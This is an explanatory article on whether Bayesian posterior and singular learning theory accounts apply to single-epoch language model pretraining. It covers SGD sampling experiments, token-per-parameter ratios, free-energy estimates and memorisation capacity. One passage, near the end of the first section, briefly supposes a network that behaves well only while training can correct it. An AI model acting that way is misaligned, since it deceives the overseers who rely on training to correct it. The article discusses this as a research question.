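# Single-epoch pretraining and the Bayesian posterior picture of language models

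## What the posterior picture claims and how language models are pretrained

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training changes them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In a large network, a huge number of weight settings fit the same examples but give different outputs on other inputs. Fitting the examples therefore doesn't fully explain why a trained network handles new inputs as it does. The posterior picture is one proposed explanation, taken from Bayesian statistics. In this picture, training acts roughly like a random draw from the functions that untrained networks compute, after discarding those that don't fit the examples.

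Researchers developed the posterior picture on small classifiers, which they trained on the same data many times until the classifiers got every training example right. Language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them about once, and their training ends while the loss is still falling. Whether the picture also applies to language models depends on exactly what it claims and how pretraining works.

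### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a source emits the letters A and B, and only two models of it are under consideration. The fair model gives A a probability of 0.5 every time, and the tilted model gives it 0.8. Before any data arrive, the fair model is assigned a probability of 0.9 and the tilted model 0.1. These two numbers are the prior. The source then emits A, A, A, A, B. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gave to this sequence, which is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031 for the fair model and 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.082 for the tilted one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result, 0.77 for the fair model and 0.23 for the tilted one, is the posterior. To predict the sixth letter, a Bayesian uses the Bayesian model average, which weights the two models' predictions by the posterior and gives A a probability of 0.77 × 0.5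 + 0.23 × 0.8 ≈ 0.57.

In machine learning terms, the negative log of the likelihood is the training loss summed over the data, which here is 3.47 for the fair model and 2.50 for the tilted one (natural logarithms). The tilted model's loss is 0.96 lower, but its log prior is also lower, by ln 9 ≈ 2.20. With fifty letters in the same proportions, the gap in loss would grow to 9.6, the gap in log prior would stay at 2.20, and the fair model's posterior would fall below 0.1%.

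In a neural network, each setting of the weights θ plays the part of a model, and the prior p(θ) is usually the distribution from which a training run draws its initial weights. Many settings compute the same function, so a prior over weights brings with it a prior over functions:

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, so P(f) is the share of weight space, measured by p(θ), that computes f. A function that takes up a large share has a high prior, even though nobody chose to favour it.

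### Versions of the claim

People who say that training is Bayesian can mean different things. The most modest version is that a trained network resembles one draw from the posterior, in that it has whatever properties nearly all of the posterior shares. The strong version is that if the same architecture is trained many times with different random numbers, each function turns up about as often as its posterior probability predicts. A third version, which does not follow from the other two, is that one network's predictions resemble the model average. In the letter example, a posterior draw predicts A with probability 0.5 or 0.8, never with the average of 0.57. A draw and the average agree only where nearly all of the posterior makes the same prediction.

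The idea grew out of work on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step to reduce the loss on a few randomly chosen examples, called a minibatch. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which sets the step size. The weights first move towards an optimum and then fluctuate around it, and with the right settings the distribution of their positions approximates the posterior near that optimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent so that the weights end up sampling the posterior. The two equations are similar, but they coincide only if the minibatch noise has the same strength in every direction and everywhere in weight space,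 which is not true for real networks. Ordinary SGD also adds no noise on purpose. *MCMC* (2025), an introduction to sampling methods, makes the usual distinction that SGD looks for one good setting of the weights while Langevin dynamics samples from a distribution over them, so the claim that SGD samples at all needs evidence.

### The evidence from small networks

The best-known evidence for the strong version is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, in which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) measured both sides of the comparison. To make functions countable, they turned each task into a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and identified each function with its string of answers on a small test set, typically 100 items. A test set of 100 items allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that agree on the training set and differ on the test set.

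To estimate how often SGD reaches each function, they drew random initial weights, trained until the first epoch (one full pass over the training data) in which the network classified every training example correctly, recorded its answers on the test set, and repeated this between 10,000 and a million times. They discarded runs that never got there. On the Bayesian side they used a likelihood of 1 for a function that fits the whole training set S and 0 for any other, so that

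P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) for every f that fits S,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all fitting functions. Nobody can find these probabilities by drawing random weights and waiting for a perfect fit. Mingard and colleagues instead used Gaussian processes, which describe exactly how infinitely wide random networks behave, and kept their real networks wide enough for the approximation to be good. With squared-error loss they could sample from this posterior directly. With cross-entropy loss they needed a further approximation, and there the match came out looser.

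The main case was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 10,000 training digits. SGD and the Bayesian calculation found 913 functions in common, which held 97.70% of the SGD probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. The same few tens of functions, out of 10³⁰, held 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian sample. Similar correlations appeared for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on 45,000 film reviews, for a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere, and for several other optimisers. Training settings did make some difference. With the Adam optimiser, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, which a posterior that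 doesn't depend on batch size cannot predict.

Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic for why a gradient-based optimiser should find functions in proportion to their volume in weight space. The prior probabilities of functions that fit the data differ by many orders of magnitude, and a function that fills vastly more of weight space than its rivals will probably also be reached from vastly more starting points. The argument depends on these large differences, and when they randomised 20% of the training labels, the posterior became much less lopsided. The functions common to both methods still held 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, and the optimiser's test error was 13.4%, against 5.80% for the Bayesian method. The agreement between the two methods therefore applies to clean, learnable data with a dominant simple answer, and it weakens when the data contain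 noise.

The comparison also assumes zero training error. Both probabilities describe functions that classify the training set perfectly, which language models never do. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so a network could get every next token right only by memorising which continuation followed which context, and its weights can't store trillions of them. If no available function fits the data exactly, P(S) is zero and the formula above divides by zero. A posterior for language models therefore has to use graded likelihoods, which lower a model's probability for each token it predicts badly. The counting method also fails, because two runs will practically never produce identical probabilities over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The strong version therefore has no direct test at the scale of language models, and its support there is extrapolated from small classifiers.

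### The pretraining recipe

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from raw text. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the token that did. Summed over n tokens this is

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is exactly the negative log likelihood of the text. In that respect pretraining is already Bayesian in form. It lacks an explicit prior. The nearest thing to one is weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights toward zero at each step.

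One example is Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version with 7 billion parameters was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. Engineers at Google repeated the run on different hardware and software, and *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss curve followed the original over all 1.41 million steps.

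Other developers hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only near the end. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) kept it at 10⁻³ for 20 trillion tokens for their model Soofi S, then lowered it to 10⁻⁵ over another 5 trillion. When they began lowering it, they also switched to a more selective data mixture, in which the share of German rose from 7.2% to about 15%. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model's developers adjusted the mixture continuously during training. The population loss is the expected loss on fresh text from the source of the training data, so in many real runs the function being minimized changes during training.

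The amount of training text per model parameter has changed a great deal. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best use of a fixed amount of training compute was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla ratio, after the model they trained. Researchers still use it in experiments. For example, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses it to set 12 billion tokens for a model of 0.6 billion parameters. Developers of models meant for deployment moved away from the ratio because a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter.

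Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through a small part of the network, so the ratio depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only those active for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such models. The table's ratios are calculated from the published sizes and token counts, and its Olmo rows cover only the main pretraining stage.

| Model | Parameters, total (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, total (active) | Report |
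|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 850 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Soofi S | 31.6 billion (3.2 billion) | 26.7 trillion | 840 (8,300) | Droste and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 113 (2,460) | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 21 (670) | *DeepSeek-V4* |

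DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of training tokens to parameters is almost exactly the old Chinchilla ratio if all its parameters are counted, and more than thirty times that if only the active ones are. The total is probably the better count for the posterior picture, since the prior covers every weight, active or not. Even by that count, every model in the table had many more tokens than parameters. Token counts also depend somewhat on the tokenizer, because each developer splits text differently. The 12.5 trillion tokens of *Motif 3* would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers its developers tried.

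### What "about one epoch" means

Developers often say that a model trained for one epoch. The model does go through the final training mixture once, but the phrase is misleading because the mixture may include some of the source text more than once.

Web text contains many duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues compared 38.7 billion web documents and found that 67% were exact duplicates. A search for near-identical pages removed 23% of what remained, and a third pass cut long passages that recurred across documents, 14% of the text by volume. Collections that have already been cleaned also overlap. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, found 2.13 trillion surplus tokens in a pool of 25.25 trillion from 152 open datasets. Duplicates can have a large effect on the epoch count. Pythia, a family of research models, trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Neural networks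 are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that this is just under one epoch of its source collection and about 1.5 epochs of the version without duplicates.

After removing accidental repetition, developers deliberately repeat some of the data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues turned a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens into a mixture of 5.93 trillion by dropping much of the web text and repeating the best of it up to seven times. Program code grew from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mixture. "One epoch" then meant one pass over this mixture. Droste and colleagues report the number of passes for every source they considered, from zero for text they rejected to 8.4 for a scarce collection of good German web pages. Overall, 16.35 trillion raw tokens became 23.05 trillion after repetition, and the first phase of training used about 20 trillion of them.

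Paraphrased text also makes repetition harder to count. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes training data that drew on about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text that language models had written by rephrasing existing pages. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens of a 20-trillion-token mixture, less than one epoch by the usual count, but its data may have repeated the same facts many times in different words. Duplicate filters that compare strings will not detect this repetition. A single pass is a fair approximation for most ordinary web pages, but a poor one for the code, mathematics and reference text that developers value most.

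"Limited by data" also needs care, because it covers two nearly opposite situations. In one, there is far more text than the parameters can store. At 16 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo occupies 14 gigabytes. Its training text, at the roughly 4.5 bytes per token of the Olmo web pool, comes to about 27 terabytes, some 1,900 times as much. Even with excellent compression, the model can store only regularities and a selection of facts. In the other situation, fresh text runs out before compute does. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. They study the extreme case, in which models have more parameters than training tokens, train on the same text repeatedly, and can overfit it. That is much closer to the conditions of Mingard and colleagues' experiments, and results from one situation need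 not hold in the other.

### What the move to language models assumes

Extending the posterior picture from odd and even digits to language models requires several assumptions. The prior must still have some influence after trillions of tokens of evidence. Many small updates, made with a chosen learning rate and a changing data mixture, must approximate conditioning on all the text at once. Training must get close enough to its end state for a posterior to describe the result, even though it stops early. Finally, random differences between runs in initial weights and data order must produce trained networks that are distributed as the posterior would predict.

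Loss curves alone cannot settle the last of these. When Amirkhanyan and colleagues started a second run of Olmo 3 from a different random initialization, its loss stayed close to the original curve for about 50,000 steps, 3.5% of the full length. But two networks with equal training loss can still disagree on inputs that the data leave open, and a posterior specifies how often they do. Some of these inputs matter for the question of which goals training selects, since a network with the goals its developers intended and a network that behaves well only while training can correct it may have the same loss. If training resembles a posterior draw, the prior probability of each kind of network is a good guide to which one to expect. Otherwise, arguments that rank goals by their simplicity or their number need another basis.

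## How much the prior can weigh against trillions of tokens

In the example of the two letter models, fifty letters were enough to overturn a prior of nine to one. The same arithmetic applies to the weights of a language model. If Lₙ(θ) is the average training loss per token at the weight setting θ, Bayes' rule in logarithms reads

log p(θ | data) = log p(θ) − n Lₙ(θ) + constant,

with the same constant for every θ. Over 15 trillion tokens, an advantage of one billionth of a nat per token (a nat is the natural-log unit of information, about 1.44 bits) adds up to 15,000 nats. A prior could cancel it only by favouring the rival setting by a factor of e¹⁵⁰⁰⁰.

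Single settings are not quite the right things to compare, though. A region of weight space with a slightly higher loss can hold far more settings that are nearly as good, and the posterior counts them all. The free energy of a region W combines the two effects:

F(W) = −log ∫_W exp(−n Lₙ(θ)) p(θ) dθ

Of two regions, the one with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability, and the odds between them are the exponential of the difference in free energy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits free energy into the training loss averaged over the posterior and the distance the data have moved the posterior from the prior.

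### The free-energy formula

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings define the same distribution. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators. Its central result approximates the free energy for large n as

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, depends on the shape of the loss around that lowest point.

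Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, begins deriving the second term with the textbook case, where one setting is best and the loss rises in every direction away from it. After n observations, settings within about 1/√n of the best one still fit the data about equally well. With d parameters, these settings fill a ball whose share of the prior is roughly n^(−d/2), and the negative log of that share is (d/2) log n. So λ = d/2 in this case, and each parameter adds ½ log n to the free energy.

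Neural networks don't fit the textbook case. Suppose a neuron has one input weight a and one output weight b, and the loss is lowest when the neuron contributes nothing to the output. Its contribution is a × b, so the loss is lowest wherever a = 0 or b = 0, and near those two lines it behaves like a²b², an example Levine also uses. When both weights range from −1 to 1, a²b² is below 0.0001 over 5.6% of the area, compared with only 0.008% for the textbook bowl, a² + b². Lowering the threshold to 0.000001 shrinks the first area by a factor of seven and the second by a factor of 100.

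In general, λ is defined as the exponent for which the share of the prior within ε of the lowest loss shrinks like ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) uses the same definition for sequence models. The bowl has λ = 1 and a²b² has λ = 1/2, although both have two parameters. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives a simpler rule in his interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). If the loss near its lowest point is a sum of squares of only some of the parameters, λ is half the number of squares.

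In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) also interpret λ log n as a message length. A sender can transmit data by first sending a set of weights, rounded to limited precision, and then the data encoded using those weights. The researchers prove that such a code can come within about λ log n of the ideal length. Weights in a flat region need fewer digits, which shortens the message. They also estimated λ for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and models with higher estimates tolerated less compression. When the weights were compressed by rounding, the relation was close to linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, however, so a calculation at that scale has to start from the upper limit, d/2.

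### An eight-billion-parameter example

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Suppose its loss is 1.8 nats per token, an assumed round figure. The two terms of the free energy are then

nL = 15 × 10¹² × 1.8 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹³ nats,

(d/2) log n = 4 × 10⁹ × 30.3 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ nats.

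The complexity term comes to at most 0.008 nats per token, less than half a percent of the loss term.

That percentage slightly overstates the weight of the data relative to the prior, because part of the 1.8 nats comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. This adds to every model's loss, and only differences in loss affect the posterior. But 0.008 nats per token is small even as a difference, and the posterior would favour any extra complexity that lowered the loss by more than that. Suppose one region of weight space had no complexity penalty and another had the full penalty for all 8 billion parameters. If the loss in the complex region were lower by 0.009 nats per token, the posterior would favour it by a factor of about e to the power of 14 billion.

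Most real alternatives differ in much less than the whole network, so much smaller gains are enough to outweigh the prior. Each effective parameter adds a penalty of half of log n, or about 15 nats over the entire training set. Suppose that storing an obscure fact takes 1,000 effective parameters and lowers the loss by 5 nats each time the fact comes up. The posterior starts to favour networks that store it after about 3,000 occurrences, or one in every five billion tokens. The prior therefore mostly influences rare material and behaviour that the training text leaves open, where the loss term is equal for all candidates and the prior keeps its full weight. The same (d/2) log n approximates the total loss that an ideal Bayesian predictor incurs while learning, so real learning curves can be compared against it.

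### What the formula leaves out

The theorem assumes independent observations, but the tokens in a document depend on each other. The loss term stays the same if whole documents are the observations instead, because the token losses in a document add up to the negative log probability of that document. With 1,000 tokens per document, n falls to 15 billion and log n to 23.4, which lowers the ceiling from 0.008 to 0.006 nats per token.

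Documents also resemble each other, which has the opposite effect. If the 15 trillion tokens carried only as much evidence as 1.5 trillion independent ones, the ceiling would rise to 0.075 nats per independent token, and the prior could have noticeably more influence.

The short formula also drops some terms. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) states the theorem with a log log n term and a remainder that doesn't grow with n. But log n is only about 30, so a remainder that scales with the number of parameters can be comparable to λ log n. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that terms of all these orders can compete.

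An exactly solvable case gives an idea of their size. Let the prior on one weight be a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on the best value, and let the loss rise as hw²/2 at a distance w from it. The complexity cost of that weight is then

½ log(1 + n h σ²).

Setting σ = 0.02 and h = 1 lowers the ceiling on the penalty by a quarter, from 15.2 nats to 11.3. With h = 10⁻¹² instead, the penalty is 0.003 nats. The data barely constrain the weight along such a direction, so the prior alone determines where it is likely to be.

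The log prior is one of the omitted constants. If training made every weight three times as large as at initialization, the log of a Gaussian prior would fall by 4 nats per weight, or 0.002 nats per token in the example. The omitted constants can change the ranking of regions with nearly equal losses, but they barely change how the prior compares with the bulk of the data.

### What the weights can store

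The amount of information that weights can hold provides a separate check on these figures. Morris and colleagues measured it by training transformers of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of random tokens, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. They calculated how much a network had memorised by subtracting its total loss in bits from the information in the dataset. As they enlarged the dataset, the result rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These measurements are lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss parameter values that store more.

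The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) quotes an earlier estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only about 0.8 bits in a similar experiment with random labels.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, 8 billion weights can store 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A loss of 1.8 nats per token is 2.6 bits, so the 15 trillion tokens contain about 3.9 × 10¹³ bits that the model fails to predict, some 1,350 times what its weights can store. If the network used its entire capacity to memorise text, its average loss would fall by only 0.0013 nats per token. Any larger difference in training loss between two networks of this size has to come mainly from learned regularities, which also help predict new text. Morris and colleagues tested a related consequence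 by trying to identify training passages of web text from their low loss. They predict from a fitted law that this method does no better than guessing for an average passage once a model has 100 or more training tokens per parameter.

The complexity ceiling and the room for memorising both depend mainly on the ratio of tokens to parameters, and the published sizes of recent models show that this ratio varies widely.

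| Model | Tokens per parameter | Complexity ceiling, (d/2) log n, in nats per token | Largest gain from memorising at 3.6 bits per parameter, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion example | 1,875 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 850 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 170 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 113 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The ceiling for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too high to show that the prior is unimportant. The model's true λ may be a small fraction of d/2, but showing this would need evidence. The memorisation figures for the two DeepSeek models are also less certain, because Morris and colleagues measured networks that use all their parameters on every token. The argument that data overwhelm the prior is strongest for small models trained far past the Chinchilla ratio, and it weakens as the total parameter count approaches the token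 count.

### The best available approximation

When the data dominate, the posterior concentrates on fewer and fewer functions, but not necessarily on the true one. The derivations by Levine and by Urdshals and colleagues both assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the source of the data exactly. No transformer reproduces the processes by which people write, so the posterior concentrates on the settings with the lowest population loss, which are the best approximations the architecture offers.

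In the example with the two letter models, suppose the source really emits A with probability 0.7, while the fair model still gives it 0.5 and the tilted model 0.8. The tilted model's expected loss is lower by 0.054 nats per letter, so after 1,000 letters the fair model's posterior probability is typically around 10⁻²². The Bayesian is then practically certain of the tilted model, even though it is wrong. Averaging the models with weights of one third on the fair one and two thirds on the tilted one would predict exactly 0.7, but Bayes' rule puts nearly all the weight on the tilted model, so the posterior average predicts about 0.8.

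Under misspecification, chance also affects which network the posterior favors. Suppose two networks tie for the lowest population loss but make different predictions. On a finite sample, the difference between their summed losses fluctuates in proportion to √n. If the difference on each token has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats and the tokens are independent, the typical gap after 15 trillion tokens is about 390,000 nats. A difference in λ of 13,000 would have about the same effect, so sampling noise can outweigh a substantial preference for simplicity when two networks have nearly equal population loss.

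### The dispute over the large-n formula

The free-energy formula describes a fixed model as n goes to infinity. A language model has billions of parameters and is trained on at most a few thousand tokens per parameter, and researchers disagree about whether the formula applies in that case.

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the limit but doubts that real networks are anywhere near it. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee that the formula holds grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. The formula also requires exact degeneracy. Adding 0.0001 × (a² + b²) to the loss a²b² gives it an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with λ = 1, but the posterior behaves as if λ were still 1/2 until n reaches roughly a hundred million. In a large network, the λ of the limit may therefore differ from the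 λ that describes the posterior at any realistic n.

Vaintrob's first example is networks that learn to add numbers modulo a fixed number. A different approximation, which experiments confirm, puts their free energy at a fixed amount per neuron. No single low point accounts for that amount, and it is irrational, whereas λ must be rational. The second example splits a weight matrix into a product of two matrices. This case has an exact formula that depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each direction. In trained networks most of these values decline gradually, with no clear gap between the large and the negligible. The singular approximation treats the small ones as zero, which gives the wrong growth with n. Vaintrob still finds the λ estimates from trained networks informative as physical measurements of the loss surface, but doesn't take them as confirmation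 of the theory behind them.

This objection affects which of several well-fitting regions the posterior prefers. The ceiling still holds, because a cruder argument gives nearly the same number at finite n. *My impression of singular learning theory* treats weights as finite-precision numbers, as they are in a computer, so the possible settings can be counted. At 16 bits per weight, 8 billion weights have 2 to the power of 128 billion settings. If the prior treats all settings alike, even a function that only one setting computes has a log prior of −8.9 × 10¹⁰ nats, or −0.006 nats per token. Nearly all of the posterior therefore lies within 0.006 nats per token of the lowest training loss that the architecture can reach. This also holds for dependent tokens and for any value of λ.

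In the interview with Filan, Murfet describes Watanabe's theorem as solid mathematics. It suggests that the posterior should jump between regions as data accumulate. If one region has a λ higher by a million and a loss lower by a millionth of a nat, the formula puts the jump to that region at about 31 trillion tokens. Experiments on toy models show such jumps. Murfet's group also found four or five distinct stages in the training of transformers with about 3 million parameters. It is less clear whether those stages reflect the same mechanism, because no rigorous argument connects the course of gradient descent to a posterior that receives more data. Murfet says that the lower-order terms are unknown in general and that the relevance to very large models is unresolved. Estimates of λ have matched known values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, but only in purely linear ones. For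 language models, Murfet trusts changes in the estimates more than their absolute values.

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, defends the posterior picture but thinks that singular learning theory explains little of it. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argues that classical statistics already guarantees generalization in the limit of infinite data for any reasonable learner. The puzzle is why networks generalize from few examples, as when a network with 500,000 parameters is trained on 50,000 images of digits. A low λ does not explain this, because it measures simplicity relative to a particular architecture. Skalse describes a 15-parameter polynomial model in which, by his account, a needlessly complicated curve has the lowest λ. Skalse thinks the real explanation is the posterior picture together with a prior that favours simple functions, because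 far more weight settings compute simple functions than complicated ones.

The replies to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* narrowed the disagreement. One reply pointed out that λ does depend on how the architecture maps weights to functions. Another explained that the overall volume of a region, which Mingard and colleagues estimated, affects only the constant term of the free energy. λ measures how much more information it takes to refine a solution that is already nearly right. Skalse agreed that low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks, but maintained that the theorems don't prove it.

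Skalse's puzzle applies less strongly to the 8-billion-parameter example, which has 1,875 training tokens per parameter. For kinds of text common in its training data, the best-fitting network should do well on new text under almost any prior. A bias towards simple functions is more useful for explaining performance where examples are scarce, as in the digit experiments and for rare material in web text.

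## Why a single pass trains on the test loss

Training on each example only once gives another reason to expect good predictions on new text, one that doesn't depend on a posterior. If a model has never seen an example before training on it, the loss on that example is effectively a test loss. Laurence Aitchison, a machine learning researcher at the University of Bristol, used this observation to argue that language models don't need Bayesian methods.

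### From the training loss to the population loss

On a fixed dataset, maximum likelihood favors overconfident predictions. Let Q_w(y | x) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to the label y for the input x. In a language model, x is the preceding text and y is the next token. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, considers a training set in which each input occurs once. The training loss is the average of −log Q_w(y | x), and it reaches its minimum of zero when the network gives probability 1 to every training label, even if the source could easily have produced a different one. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates the problem with a coin. After two heads in two tosses, maximum likelihood predicts heads with certainty, whereas a Bayesian who started with every bias equally probable predicts heads with probability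 3/4.

Aitchison then describes the Bayesian prediction as the solution to a different minimization problem. Write θ* for the true source of the data. The population loss is

L(w; θ*) = −E[log Q_w(y | x)],

where the expectation runs over pairs x, y from θ*. A Bayesian doesn't know θ* but can average this loss over the posterior for θ*. The result is the loss on data from a mixture of the candidate sources, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The best predictions for such data are the mixture's own probabilities, which are the Bayesian model average. In the example with two letter models, the posterior after five letters was 0.77 for the fair model and 0.23 for the tilted one. The expected loss from giving A a probability of q is then −0.57 ln q − 0.43 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at the model average, q = 0.57.

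In single-pass training, the true source supplies the samples. If wₜ are the current weights, the average loss on a minibatch of B new examples,

−(1/B) Σ log Q_wₜ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

has the expected value L(wₜ; θ*), although nobody knows θ*. This requires the new examples to be independent of wₜ once the source is given, and they are, because only earlier examples have influenced the weights. The minibatch gradient is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss.

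On a second pass, the model is no longer independent of the data. Suppose a source emits A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise, a model gives each letter a probability of 0.5, and one update raises the probability of the letter it used to 0.6. The model's population loss is then 0.63 nats if that letter was A and 0.79 if it was B, but the loss on the letter itself is 0.51 in both cases. The loss on a reused letter therefore underestimates the population loss, and its gradient makes the model more certain of that letter.

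Aitchison concludes that single-pass pretraining should not make a model increasingly overconfident, and that explicitly Bayesian methods would add computation without improving its calibration. In a calibrated model, predictions made with 80% probability come true 80% of the time. If the model instead gives them 90%, its average loss on them rises from 0.50 to 0.54 nats, so training on fresh examples moves it back toward 80% on average. As evidence, Aitchison cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's next-token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining.

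### What an unbiased gradient leaves open

The independence holds only at the moment of each update. The final weights depend on the whole training set, so their loss on it can be lower than their loss on new text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in billion-parameter models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and found that it shrank steadily as weight decay increased. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) found a gap close to zero in a smaller model, even without weight decay. Such a gap doesn't contradict Aitchison, since a model can memorize some of its training text without predicting new text any worse.

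A bigger limitation of the posterior picture is that two methods can share an objective and still make different predictions. If the prior is right, the Bayesian model average is the best possible prediction from n examples. An unbiased gradient guarantees only that each step points in the right direction on average, so we can infer little from it about how much a model learns from each example.

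Estimating the mean of a source from 1,000 numbers shows how much less accurate single-pass gradient descent can be than the Bayesian answer. The numbers have variance 1, the first guess is off by 1, and each step moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards the next number. This is single-pass gradient descent on the squared error, with unbiased gradients. With η = 0.001, the final expected squared error is 0.136, mostly because the estimate is still too close to its starting point. With η = 0.1, it is 0.053, because the estimate depends too heavily on the last few numbers. The plain average of all 1,000 numbers, which is also the Bayesian answer under a nearly flat prior, has an expected squared error of 0.001.

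Language models depend on the optimizer in a similar way. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 2.6 billion tokens of web text, reached a validation loss of 3.34 with Adam, 3.60 with a modified version of SGD, and 5.00 with plain SGD. All three optimizers got unbiased gradients from fresh data, so fresh data cannot explain the differences in loss. Aitchison argues that faster optimizers become more valuable when training uses each example only once.

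The argument also doesn't determine which of several good functions training finds. Aitchison claims only that descent with sufficiently small learning rates reaches a local optimum of the population loss. Networks with similar losses can still differ in other ways. Han and colleagues trained several versions of a one-billion-parameter model on 140 tokens per parameter. The validation loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1 and slightly worse, 2.621, with 0.3. After further training on reasoning tasks, however, the model trained with a weight decay of 0.3 did noticeably better.

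The link to the model average also fails if the posterior's candidates don't include the true source, as is the case when transformers are trained on human writing. So Aitchison gives a good reason not to expect overfitting in a single pass, but no reason to think the trained network predicts as a Bayesian would from the same text.

### Generalization as fast learning on fresh data

Four years before Aitchison's paper, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, used single-pass training to explain why networks trained for many epochs generalize. The usual approach splits the test error into the training error and the gap between the two. For a network with zero training error this is no help, because the gap is then the whole test error. They proposed a different split:

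test error = test error after the same number of steps on fresh data + bootstrap error.

"The Deep Bootstrap Framework" calls training on fresh data the Ideal World and ordinary training on repeated data the Real World. The bootstrap error is the difference in test error between the two. If it is small, explaining why a network generalizes reduces to explaining how fast it learns from fresh data.

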